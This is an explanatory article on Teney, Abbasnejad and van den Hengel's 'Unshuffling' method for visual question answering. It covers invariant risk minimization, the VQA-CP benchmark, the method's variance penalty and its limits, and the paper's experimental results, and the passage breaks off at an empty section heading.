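# Damien Teney's "Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization" and learning what stays stable across training environments

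## Spurious correlations and the idea of separate training environments

*Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2021), by Damien Teney, Ehsan Abbasnejad and Anton van den Hengel, is a machine learning paper about training models to stay accurate when the data changes. A first version appeared online in February 2020 under a shorter title, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2021. Engineers normally shuffle all their training examples together. Teney and colleagues instead divide the training set into subsets that differ by design, and train a model to rely on the patterns that hold in all of them. They tested the method on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image. The method draws on invariant risk minimization (IRM), a principle another group proposed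 in 2019.

### What ordinary training absorbs

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool all the examples and look for the model with the smallest average error. With n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM solves

minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula doesn't account for why an input and an answer go together, so any feature that lowers the average loss is worth using. That is harmless as long as future examples come from the same distribution as the training set, which most of the theory of ERM assumes.

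Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Suppose most of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. The color of the ground then predicts the label well, and a network can learn it far more easily than the shape of the animal. A network that maps green to "cow" and beige to "camel" reaches a low training error but labels a cow on a beach as a camel. The link between ground and species is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The link between the animal's shape and its species is a stable, or invariant, correlation, which is equally predictive wherever the photograph was taken. A test on photographs held out at random from the same collection cannot distinguish the two, because most of the cows in it also stand on grass. Distinguishing them requires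 an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial image recognition service. It labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows at the seaside. They then measured the effect using pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras made errors on 19% of new pictures from those cameras and on 41% of pictures from nine others. Both sets came from the same region and had the same species in similar proportions, so the change of scene is the likely cause. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%,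 but the rate for the nine other cameras was still more than twice as high.

Larger models trained on far more data still have this problem. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained a small add-on network for CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, using African wildlife photographs. Accuracy was 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones. The species also differ between the continents, so the scenery accounts for only part of the drop. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading visual cue, such as an open umbrella under a sunny sky, which can lead a model to answer "rainy". They tested 15 vision-language models, all from 2025 or earlier, which scored roughly 30 to 50 percentage points lower on generated images containing such a cue than on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. However, they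 kept only cues that had already lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points, so the result establishes that the weakness exists but provides little evidence of how often it matters.

### What shuffling throws away

More data of the same kind does not help, because the correlation between grass and cows really is in the data. The IRM researchers looked instead at how the data is handled before training. Examples come from particular places, dates and people, and the strength of a spurious correlation tends to vary between sources. Suppose one photographer works in the Alps, where 95% of the cows stand on grass, and another on the coast, where 70% do. Comparing the two albums shows that grass is an unreliable cue, while a cow's shape works equally well in both. Pooling the albums in equal parts and shuffling them leaves only the average, 82.5%, which hides the variation.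 The researchers therefore argue that shuffling destroys the information that distinguishes stable patterns from spurious ones, which explains the word "unshuffling" in the title of Teney's paper.

An environment, in this literature, is a subset of the data that was collected or selected under its own conditions and so has its own distribution. Splitting a dataset at random does not produce useful environments, because the subsets follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable produces different distributions, but can also create new spurious correlations or break the stable one. In the extreme case of splitting the photographs by label, one subset would hold only cows and the other only camels, and the best rule in each would be to always give the same answer, regardless of the picture.

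Given suitable environments, IRM turns stability into a condition on the model. It treats the model as two parts: a feature extractor Φ, which turns an input into a vector, and a classifier head w, which turns the vector into an answer. Write Rₑ(w∘Φ) for the average loss, or risk, of the combined model in environment e. IRM then solves

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(·∘Φ) in every environment e

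The first line alone is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. The second line requires that refitting the head to any one environment would not lower the risk in that environment. If Φ passes on the color of the ground, the best head for the Alpine album relies on color more than the best head for the coastal one, so no single head is optimal for both. The condition can hold only if Φ leaves color out. Accuracy can still differ between environments. One album may be blurrier and produce more errors, as long as the same head is the best available for each. Features that carry no information also satisfy the condition, but minimizing the sum of risks in the first line rules them out.

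As written, the problem contains a separate optimization for every environment inside the main one, which is impractical for a neural network. The IRM researchers therefore trained with an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes the head at multiplication by 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself, and asks of each environment whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error there. If the fixed head is already optimal, the slope of the error with respect to the scale is zero. IRMv1 adds the squared slope to the objective as a penalty:

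minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The number λ sets how much extra training error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller penalty. Unshuffling keeps the principle but penalizes differences between classifier heads instead.

### A worked example with two variables

The first example in the IRM paper is small enough to solve by hand. It generates three quantities in order, with independent noise of mean zero at each step:

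- X₁ = noise of variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. Fitting a least-squares regression separately in each gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
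| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same solution in both environments. Any regression that includes X₂ has coefficients that depend on σ². In IRM's terms, if the feature extractor outputs X₁ and discards X₂, the same head, multiplication by 1, is optimal in both environments.

ERM instead, when trained on equal amounts of data pooled from the two environments, gives a weight of about 0.06 to X₁ and 0.94 to X₂, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. The mean squared error of this pooled rule is below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses X₁ alone. Dropping X₂ therefore greatly increases the error on shuffled data, and helps only when something interferes with X₂. If a new environment fixes X₂ at 1,000 regardless of Y, the pooled rule's predictions are off by more than 900,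 while the X₁ rule performs exactly as before.

In the same example, the IRMv1 penalty detects a mismatch that pooling hides. For the pooled rule, the slope of the error with respect to the scale of the predictions is about +0.59 where σ² = 10 and −0.59 where σ² = 20, because its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. The two slopes cancel on pooled data, so ERM leaves the rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, which prevents the cancellation. Both slopes are zero for the X₁ rule. The only other linear rule with that property always predicts zero and has twice the error. The penalty needs a large weight, though, because the X₁ rule scores better than the pooled rule on the IRMv1 objective only when λ exceeds about 41.

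### Visual question answering and VQA-CP

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What color is the dog?". Researchers usually treat the task as classification, in which the model scores each of a thousand or more candidate answers, as Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. The opening words of the question are spuriously correlated with the answer, as pasture is with cows.

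Spurious correlations can be very good predictors. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, scored 87%. This was partly because annotators wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower unless they can see one.

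Goyal and colleagues responded with a second version, VQA v2. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar images and asked them to pick one where the question still applied but had a different answer. Workers found no such image for 22% of the questions, and the answers became more even but not uniform. The training and test sets continued to share one distribution, so guessing habits a model learned in training still helped it on the test.

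VQA-CP, short for VQA under Changing Priors, removes that reward. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built it by redistributing the existing VQA data. They merged the training and validation questions and sorted them into 65 types by their first few words. Within each type, they grouped questions that had the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes in another. They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. To keep the test from depending on unfamiliar vocabulary, they gave priority in training to the groups that covered the most words already in the test set, and they stopped filling the test set at about a third of the data. For the version made from VQA v2, this gave about 438,000 training questions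 and 220,000 test questions, and 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in training. Both sets contain the same kinds of photograph.

As a result, apart from some leakage where annotators disagreed, no pairing of question type and answer appears in both sets, and an answer that is common for a given type in training is rare in the test. In version 1 of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The Unshuffling paper uses the same example to describe its data, although its experiments use version 2, where Agrawal and colleagues found that the most common answer was "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

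Existing models did badly on the new split. A model given only the question, with no image, scored 43% on VQA v2 and 16% on VQA-CP v2. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time that also received the image, fell from 52% to 25%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 60% to 36%. Much of the accuracy on VQA v2 had evidently come from the wording of the questions.

Current models may have the same habit, but this is harder to establish. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote several questions for each of 540 images and tested eleven models. All eleven did worst on the questions written from the image alone, without an existing question as a starting point. The researchers interpret this as reliance on textual cues, but those questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the reference answers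 to them. When the researchers withheld the images from six of the smaller models, accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%, even on the original benchmark questions. At least on this material, then, most of these models' correct answers depended on the image.

VQA-CP has a clear spurious correlation and a test that penalizes models for relying on it, but it does not come divided into the environments that a method like IRM needs. Each training question is labeled with one of the 65 question types, which offer a natural way to group the questions. Researchers still have to decide whether to use these labels and how to divide the groups among environments.

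## How the method trains a model, and what its objective guarantees

The first step is to divide the training questions into environments, since VQA-CP does not specify how to do so. Teney and colleagues split the training set into E disjoint subsets that together contain every example. The researcher has to supply a split in which only the spurious correlations vary, because the algorithm does not find one. This can be done by using question types, clustering similar questions or keeping two datasets apart, for example. Teney and colleagues attribute any improvement to the knowledge the researcher provides through the split.

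### One feature extractor and several heads

All the environments share one feature extractor Φ, but each environment e has its own linear classifier head Wₑ. In the VQA experiments, Φ is a neural network that turns a question and an image into a vector of 512 numbers. Each head turns that vector into scores for about 2,000 candidate answers, so it is a matrix of roughly a million weights.

An example from environment e passes through Φ and then only through Wₑ, so its error changes the shared extractor and that one head. With nothing to connect them, the heads would each adapt to the peculiarities of their own environment, as with the Alpine and coastal albums. The method discourages this with a variance regularizer, a penalty that grows as the heads move apart:

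minimize over Φ and W₁, …, W_E: Σₑ Rₑ(Wₑ∘Φ) + λ · Var(W₁, …, W_E)

Rₑ is again the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (The paper sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it. If the environments are equally large, this only changes the scale of λ.) A feature with the same best weight in every environment adds nothing to the penalty. If the best weight differs, either the heads keep different weights and the penalty rises, or they move toward a shared weight and the loss rises. Teney and colleagues expect training to remove these unstable features from Φ.

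A test question comes from an unknown environment, which has no head, so the model uses the arithmetic mean of the trained heads, W̄. Because the heads are linear, this is the same as averaging their scores. The VQA model then applies a nonlinear function that converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, so the result differs from an ordinary ensemble, which averages the final outputs. The authors also tried the median and found no significant difference, since the penalty had made the heads very similar.

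Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel preferred this penalty to IRMv1 for practical reasons. In the first version of *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020), they report that they could not get IRMv1, whose objective is non-convex, to work on any practical task. Their own objective trained stably.

### Absolute and relative variance

The paper gives two formulas for the penalty:

- Absolute variance: (1/E) Σₑ ‖Wₑ − W̄‖²
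- Relative variance: (1/E) Σₑ (‖Wₑ − W̄‖ / ‖Wₑ‖₁)²

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The authors introduced the relative version because the size of the weights varied widely early in training, which made it hard to find one good value of λ. A head has about a million weights, so the divisor is large and the relative variance is very small. λ therefore has to be much larger than for the absolute version.

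The relative version also prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by rescaling its features. If every feature is multiplied by a number γ and every head is divided by γ, the predictions stay the same, but the absolute variance is divided by γ². A large enough γ therefore makes the absolute penalty arbitrarily small at any λ. The relative variance does not change, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. In the worked example, the two regressions on X₂ have coefficients 0.952 and 0.976, which give an absolute variance of 0.000135 and a relative variance of 0.000145. If the network outputs 10·X₂ instead, the coefficients become 0.0952 and 0.0976, and the absolute variance falls to 0.00000135 with no change in the predictions.

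An early form of the penalty in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) had the opposite problem, because it shrank when the features shrank and the head grew. They solved this by holding the head constant. Dividing by the size of the head, as Unshuffling does, protects only against rescaling all the features at once. If the network magnifies a single unstable feature and the heads reduce only that feature's weight, differences between the heads on that feature still add less to the penalty.

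### Environments as interventions

The published paper justifies the method in causal terms. Like the IRM researchers, Teney and colleagues argue that a single shuffled dataset isn't enough to identify which correlations are reliable, so the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the network or a set of environments. They treat each environment as an intervention, meaning an outside change to part of the process that generated the data, and assume that these interventions affect only variables that are spuriously correlated with the answer. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that changing one part of a causal process leaves the others as they were. Under these assumptions, the link from the remaining variables to the answer stays the same in every environment.

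The first version of "Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization" gives a hypothetical example. Annotators of one dataset write mostly short questions, usually with the answer "yes", and annotators of another write longer ones, usually with the answer "no". Question length then predicts the answer, but moving a long question from one dataset to the other would not change its answer, while changing the image generally would. In causal notation, where do(·) means setting a variable from outside, P(answer | do(length)) = P(answer), while P(answer | do(image)) ≠ P(answer). The paper suggests building environments in which the relationship between length and answer varies while the overall mix of answers stays similar.

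The authors say in a footnote that they aim only for a model that predicts well and do not claim to identify a causal one. Their argument still depends on what the interventions affect, and their VQA-CP split by question type does not clearly meet the requirement. They assign the 65 types to environments at random and divide a type only when needed to keep the environments equal in size, so most types occur in a single environment. If all the "What sport" questions are in one environment, nothing in the others contradicts the rule that the answer is "tennis". If a type is divided at random, the rule holds equally well in both parts. Question type is then a stable feature by IRM's definition, and even an exact solution to the IRM problem could keep it. The split does vary coarser cues, such as the word "What", which goes with sports in one environment and colors in another. Discouraging those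 cues may well help on VQA-CP, but it does not follow from the causal argument that this should be enough.

### The distance penalty in the IRM paper

Arjovsky and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between classifiers, but rejected the idea. For given features, they computed the exact least-squares head for each environment and measured its squared distance from the shared head. They tested this penalty on the two-variable example, with features X₁ and c·X₂ and a shared head of (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. At c = 0 the features contain only X₁, and the penalty should be lowest.

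The penalty is zero at c = 0, but it jumps as soon as c differs from zero. The exact head compensates for a small c with a large weight, so in the environment with σ² = 10 the squared distance is 1.7 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01. The penalty then falls as c grows and more of X₂ gets through. The paper describes it as approaching zero, though in this environment the formula levels off at 0.83. Either way, an optimizer that follows the slope moves away from the right answer. Heavy regularization of the regressions did not fix these problems, so the researchers switched to measuring how far the shared head violates the equations that define the optimum. This quantity is smooth, and IRMv1 generalizes it to other losses.

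Unshuffling also penalizes distances between heads, but this objection does not directly apply to it, because training adjusts the heads together with Φ instead of recomputing exact optima for each set of features. The heads can therefore share a compromise weight. At c = 0.01, exact regressions put weights of 90.9 and 95.2 on the second feature. Under Unshuffling's objective, both heads can use 93.75, which makes their difference zero and raises the summed squared error only from 1.861 to 1.875. This removes the jump, but also most of the pressure to discard X₂.

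### Why the objective does not rule out a spurious feature

The cost of allowing compromise follows from a short calculation. It is not a published result, but it takes only a few lines to check. For any fixed features Φ, define three quantities:

- S(Φ) is the lowest total loss when each environment has its own head and there is no penalty.
- U(Φ) is the lowest value of Unshuffling's objective.
- P(Φ) is the lowest total loss with one shared head, which is the pooled ERM loss.

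Then, at every λ,

S(Φ) ≤ U(Φ) ≤ P(Φ)

The left inequality holds because the penalty is never negative. The right one holds because the heads can be equal, which makes the penalty zero and leaves the pooled loss. If Φ is perfectly invariant, one head is the best in every environment, so separate heads cannot lower the loss and all three quantities are equal.

Now suppose ERM prefers a spurious feature to an invariant one, so that P(spurious) < P(invariant). It follows that

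U(spurious) ≤ P(spurious) < P(invariant) = U(invariant)

The global minimum of Unshuffling's objective therefore cannot be at the invariant feature either. This is true for any λ, since the argument does not involve λ, and for both variance formulas.

The worked example shows how small the penalty's effect can be. Suppose Φ must pass on only X₁ or only X₂. With X₁, the squared errors are 10 and 20. With X₂, the error in each environment is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which happens to equal the regression coefficient. The table uses the absolute variance and features at their original scale.

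| Feature | λ | Heads | Summed squared error | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | any | 1 and 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.952 and 0.976 | 1.928 | 0 | 1.928 |
| X₂ | 100 | 0.962 and 0.971 | 1.931 | 0.002 | 1.933 |
| X₂ | toward infinity | 0.968 and 0.968 | 1.935 | toward 0 | 1.935 |

The penalty can add less than 0.008 to the objective for X₂, too little to offset its lead of 28. IRM's constraint would exclude X₂ regardless of the lead, because the best head is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. IRMv1 also penalizes both the compromise head of 0.968 and the pooled rule on both variables, and the X₁ rule scores better once λ exceeds about 36.

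Compared with training separate heads, the penalty favors stable features. It can raise the objective for an unstable feature from S up to P, the value it already has under ERM, but no higher, and it leaves the objective for an invariant feature unchanged. At a moderate λ, the objective can favor stable features less than ERM does. For example, if the variance of the noise in X₂ is raised from 1 to 31, ERM correctly chooses X₁, which has a summed error of 30 against 30.5 for X₂. With separate heads, X₂ has an error of only 29.6, so under the absolute variance, Unshuffling's objective is lower for X₂ whenever λ is below about 91.

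Nearly the same objective had already appeared in federated learning, which trains models across many phones or other devices without collecting their data in one place. In *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, Hanzely and Richtárik (2020) give each device its own model and penalize its squared distance from the average. With the features held fixed, this has the same form as Unshuffling with the absolute variance. They prove, for smooth and strongly convex losses, that the total loss rises with λ but never exceeds that of the best single model, and that the separate models converge to that model as λ grows. They see the lower loss at smaller λ as an advantage, because they want each model to suit its own device. Their theory does not address which features a network will learn.

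One of their theorems also helps to explain the difference from IRMv1. At the optimum, each model differs from the average in proportion to the slope of its own loss, divided by λ. In Unshuffling's notation, Wₑ − W̄ = −(E/2λ) ∇Rₑ(Wₑ), where the gradient is with respect to the head. Substituting this into the penalty gives

λ · Var = (E/4λ) Σₑ ‖∇Rₑ(Wₑ)‖²

Like IRMv1's penalty, this one is a sum of squared slopes, but with λ in the denominator. In the table's row for λ = 100, the slopes are +0.41 and −0.41, and the formula gives the penalty of 0.002. Increasing λ strengthens IRMv1's penalty on an unstable feature, but in Unshuffling it brings the heads together until the penalty vanishes.

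A method can give each environment its own head and still have a guarantee. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) does this, but it uses the average of the heads for every prediction during training, not only at test time. Training adjusts each head in turn to lower the average's error in that head's own environment. It reaches equilibrium when no such adjustment lowers the error. Since changing one head can move the average anywhere, the average must then be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's condition. Ahuja and colleagues prove that equilibrium and IRM's condition are equivalent for linear heads and several other classes. With X₂ there is no equilibrium, because adjusting one head moves the average toward 0.952 and adjusting the other moves it toward 0.976. With X₁, any two heads that average 1 are at equilibrium, even 0.5 and 1.5, so invariance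 does not require the heads to agree.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They write that stationary points satisfying the IRM principle also solve their problem, but not the reverse, and they leave to further work the question of when IRM's guarantees might apply. The X₁ rule satisfies IRM, yet its objective is about 15 times higher than the X₂ rule's, so "solve" cannot mean reaching the global minimum here.

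The calculation covers only global minima, which gradient descent on a neural network may never reach. The authors also stop training at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, and they test the mean of the heads, which is not the model whose loss they minimized unless the heads are equal. Any of these could lead to more stable features than ERM finds, and in the experiments the regularizer made a large difference. But the penalty would not keep a model at the stable rule once it got there. If the feature is X₁ + c·X₂ and both heads equal 1, raising c slightly above zero lowers the summed squared error by about 60c, while the penalty stays at zero. IRMv1 also allows some drift at any finite λ, but its penalty grows with c, and a larger λ stops the drift earlier.

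## The experiments on visual question answering

Teney and colleagues tested their method on VQA-CP, on a dataset with rephrased questions, and on two ordinary VQA datasets combined. The results date from 2020 and 2021. Their network is a 2018 design called "bottom-up and top-down attention", which receives each image as 36 vectors describing its regions. Most competing methods on VQA-CP used the same design. It is far weaker than current vision-language models, so the differences between versions of the training procedure are more informative than the accuracies. Experiments on five vision-language models from 2025, in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), indicate that the underlying problem persists and that expectations based on language can still override visual evidence.

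### VQA-CP with different splits

The researchers held out 8,000 random VQA-CP training questions as a validation set. This set follows the training distribution but the official test set does not, so comparing the two scores shows whether a version's gains under changed conditions come with losses under familiar ones. Most comparisons use only "other" questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number, because a model can score well on the rest by guessing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

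| Version | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 54.74 | 43.33 |
| Random environments | 53.34 | 43.51 |
| Environments from clustered questions | 54.10 | 46.35 |
| Environments from labeled question types | 53.87 | 47.60 |
| Question types, best alternating schedule | 53.98 | 48.06 |
| Absolute instead of relative variance | 51.44 | 46.17 |
| No variance regularizer | 40.76 | 39.14 |

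Training with random environments is the most useful control. It keeps the separate heads, the penalty and the averaging, but the split carries no information, and test accuracy is only 0.18 points above ERM. Splitting by question type adds another 4.1 points. The benefit therefore depends on how the researchers divided the data, as they had predicted, not just on the extra heads.

Removing the variance regularizer lowers the score on the test set by 8.5 points, and "Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization" calls the regularizer crucial. But removing it also lowers the score by 13 points on the validation set, where spurious correlations still help. Much of the drop may occur because averaging the heads produces a bad classifier when nothing has kept them similar. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the regularizer removes spurious features.

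Varying the penalty weight λ is more informative. Accuracy had a clear optimum, and higher values of λ generally did better than lower ones. One would expect an optimum at a finite λ if the method does something ERM does not, since a very large λ forces the heads together and leads back to a single shared head.

The 48.06% in the table comes from alternating the updates, so that one batch of examples adjusts the feature extractor and the next adjusts the heads. Teney and his coauthors tried this after zero, two, four and six epochs of ordinary joint updates, and test accuracy ranged from 47.38% to 48.06%. The best test score came with four epochs, but validation accuracy was marginally higher with zero, so choosing by validation would have given 47.71% on the test. They did not use alternation in their other experiments, and 47.60% is the fairer figure for the method.

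When the environments were built from question types, accuracy peaked at 15 environments, with about four types in each. Teney and colleagues suggest that with more environments, each has too little data and variety. They also tried assigning types to maximize or minimize how much the mix of answers differed between environments, but random assignment worked best. Random assignment keeps the mix fairly similar until the environments become too small, which they suggest also contributes to the decline beyond 15.

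The clustered version did not use the labels. It represented each question by the words it contained, ignoring their order, and grouped similar questions with the k-means algorithm. The researchers then randomly assigned the clusters to environments. This kept about 70% of the improvement over ERM. A variant that represented each question by the average of its word vectors did slightly worse.

The supplement to the paper lists other ways of clustering the data, by answers, question words, image features and all combinations of these, but none helped on either familiar or changed data. It does not explain how clustering by "question words" differed from the successful version. The failure with answers fits the theory, because splitting by answer also changes the stable link between image and answer. The failure with image features is harder to interpret. Splitting by image features might discourage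 shortcuts based on the image, but VQA-CP was not designed to test for that.

### Comparison with other methods

The researchers also trained on all of VQA-CP, including yes/no and number questions, with 15 environments based on question types. Overall test accuracy rose from 37.87% with the baseline to 42.39% with Unshuffling. Unshuffling's results varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.32 points compared with 0.24 for the baseline, but the gain in accuracy was well above both.

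A 2019 method by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer scored 52.01%. It trains the main model together with a simple one that captures the usual answers to each question type, so that the main model learns them less. Its lead over Unshuffling comes entirely from yes/no questions (72.58% against 47.72%) and number questions (31.12% against 14.43%). On "other" questions, Unshuffling was ahead by 47.24% to 46.97%. That 0.27-point margin is too small to be strong evidence, especially as the paper gives no standard deviation for this category.

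Teney and colleagues write that their method surpasses all others on "other" questions, which is true of the methods in their table. The *VQA-CP Leaderboard*, which collects published results online, lists several higher scores. MUTANT, a 2020 method, reached 50.78% with the same type of network, and GGE-DQ, presented at the same conference as Unshuffling, reached 49.59%. The leaderboard lists Unshuffling as one of the few entries with a validation set and MUTANT as having none, so the comparison with MUTANT is not entirely fair to Unshuffling.

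Averaging the predictions of four independently trained models raised the "other" score to 46.44% for the baseline and 49.18% for Unshuffling. Since the gap remained, Unshuffling's gain is not just the usual benefit of combining several models. With retraining on VQA v2, both methods reached 61.1% overall accuracy, but Unshuffling scored lower in all three categories, by up to 1.9 points. The overall and category scores cannot come from the same runs, and the paper mentions a slight decrease.

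### Rephrased questions and combined datasets

The second use involves GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from annotated images. About 17% of the training questions in its balanced version come with up to three equivalent forms, such as "Is there a fence in the scene?" and "Do you see a fence?". Teney and colleagues made four environments, each containing every question in one of its forms. Questions without alternatives appeared unchanged in all four. Rephrasing a question does not change its answer, so this split meets the method's causal assumption more clearly than splitting by question type does.

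| Training examples | ERM | Rephrasings added as extra data | Unshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 28.42 | 27.69 | 32.91 |
| 188,000 | 43.99 | 43.85 | 45.01 |

Just adding the rephrasings to the training set did not help. The authors attribute this to the mix of training questions becoming less like that of the test. They trained this baseline on exactly the same questions in every batch as Unshuffling, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the heads and the penalty. But they report no run with four identical environments, which would show whether the heads and the penalty help with scarce data even when the environments do not differ.

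The gain shrank from 4.5 points to 1.0 as the data grew, and was imperceptible on the full training set. "Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization" attributes this to the full set already covering the variety of phrasings and concepts. With 188,000 examples, the benefit was also uneven, and accuracy on questions that compare objects fell from 51.95% to 48.90%. Another GQA experiment used the balanced training set as one environment and the larger unbalanced set as the other, and accuracy on the balanced validation set decreased.

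For the third use, the researchers treated VQA v2 and Visual Genome, another collection of questions about images, as two environments. Training on the pooled data gave an accuracy of 63.32% on the VQA v2 validation set, and Unshuffling gave 63.80%, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.17 points. Unshuffling without the variance regularizer gave 62.18%, which is lower than training on the pooled data. The researchers describe the improvement as very small, but they also found it with a second implementation of the baseline. A four-model ensemble improved by even less, from 65.47% to 65.73%.

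The GQA and Visual Genome experiments suggest that the method can make somewhat better use of limited or mixed data. Neither used a test set designed to break a spurious correlation, so the evidence for better out-of-distribution accuracy comes from VQA-CP.

### Goodhart's law and VQA-CP

Teney and his two coauthors on Unshuffling worked with Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan to examine the VQA-CP benchmark itself in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. The subtitle refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. They argue that three common practices had made high scores on VQA-CP poor evidence of generalization.

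Three practices can make results on VQA-CP misleading. The first is exploiting how the benchmark was built. A method can gain accuracy by avoiding the answers that are common in training, without understanding images any better. The second is choosing settings and stopping points on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. This gives researchers information about the changed distribution that they are not supposed to have. The third is retraining a method on VQA v2 before checking its accuracy on familiar data. VQA v2 has a more even mix of answers, so avoiding common answers reduces accuracy much less there.

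To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built deliberately useless or very simple methods. One picks answers at random, weighted by how often they occur in training for each question type, and a variant inverts those frequencies. Another forbids a trained model's top answer. The most serious one, the random-image regularizer, pairs training questions with unrelated images and penalizes the model for scoring the correct answer highly, since the image provides no evidence for it. All results below are from models trained on VQA-CP.

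| Method | Validation, all | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Random answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Top answer forbidden | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

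The inverted random answers, which use only a question's opening words and no image, beat every published method in the paper's comparison on yes/no and number questions. They score almost zero on "other" questions, which have too many plausible answers to guess from. The random-image regularizer has the highest overall test score, ahead of Clark and colleagues' 52.01%, but loses 10.5 points on the validation set. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss appears to be only 2.7 points. The paper therefore recommends testing the same model on both familiar and changed data, and focusing on "other" questions.

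Unshuffling follows much of this advice. Its main comparisons use "other" questions and report both scores for the same model, although the comparison with other methods on the full dataset includes retraining on VQA v2. The Goodhart paper credits Unshuffling with using a held-out validation set for tuning. However, plain ERM has the highest validation score in the first table above, so nobody would choose Unshuffling based on validation accuracy alone. The Goodhart paper also criticizes Unshuffling, among other methods, for its use of question types. It notes that the method could reduce reliance on other kinds of bias, but that VQA-CP would not show the benefit.

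The paper's baseline is also stronger. On "other" questions alone, ordinary training reached 45.96%, compared with 43.33% in the Unshuffling experiments, and the random-image regularizer reached 47.95%, close to Unshuffling's best of 48.06%. Against the stronger baseline, Unshuffling's lead shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.1. However, the researchers inflated their own models' scores by choosing the stopping epoch on the test set, deliberately following the practice they criticize. Unshuffling also lost less accuracy on familiar data, 0.8 points compared with 2.3 for the random-image regularizer. Neither paper reports results for Unshuffling with the stronger baseline.

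Later benchmarks confirmed that a gain on VQA-CP may not carry over to other tests. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built nine test sets from VQA v2, each containing rare answers for a different cue, such as the question type, a keyword or an object in the image. Clark and colleagues' method improved its base model by 10.4 points on VQA-CP, but on the nine sets the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The same method had one of the lowest accuracies on rare question-answer pairs in *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020), a study based on GQA. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2021), with Teney as a coauthor, found existing remedies largely ineffective against shortcuts that combine words with visual elements. Si and colleagues did not include Unshuffling, so their results give only indirect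 reason for caution about its VQA-CP gain.

### The dispute over question-type labels

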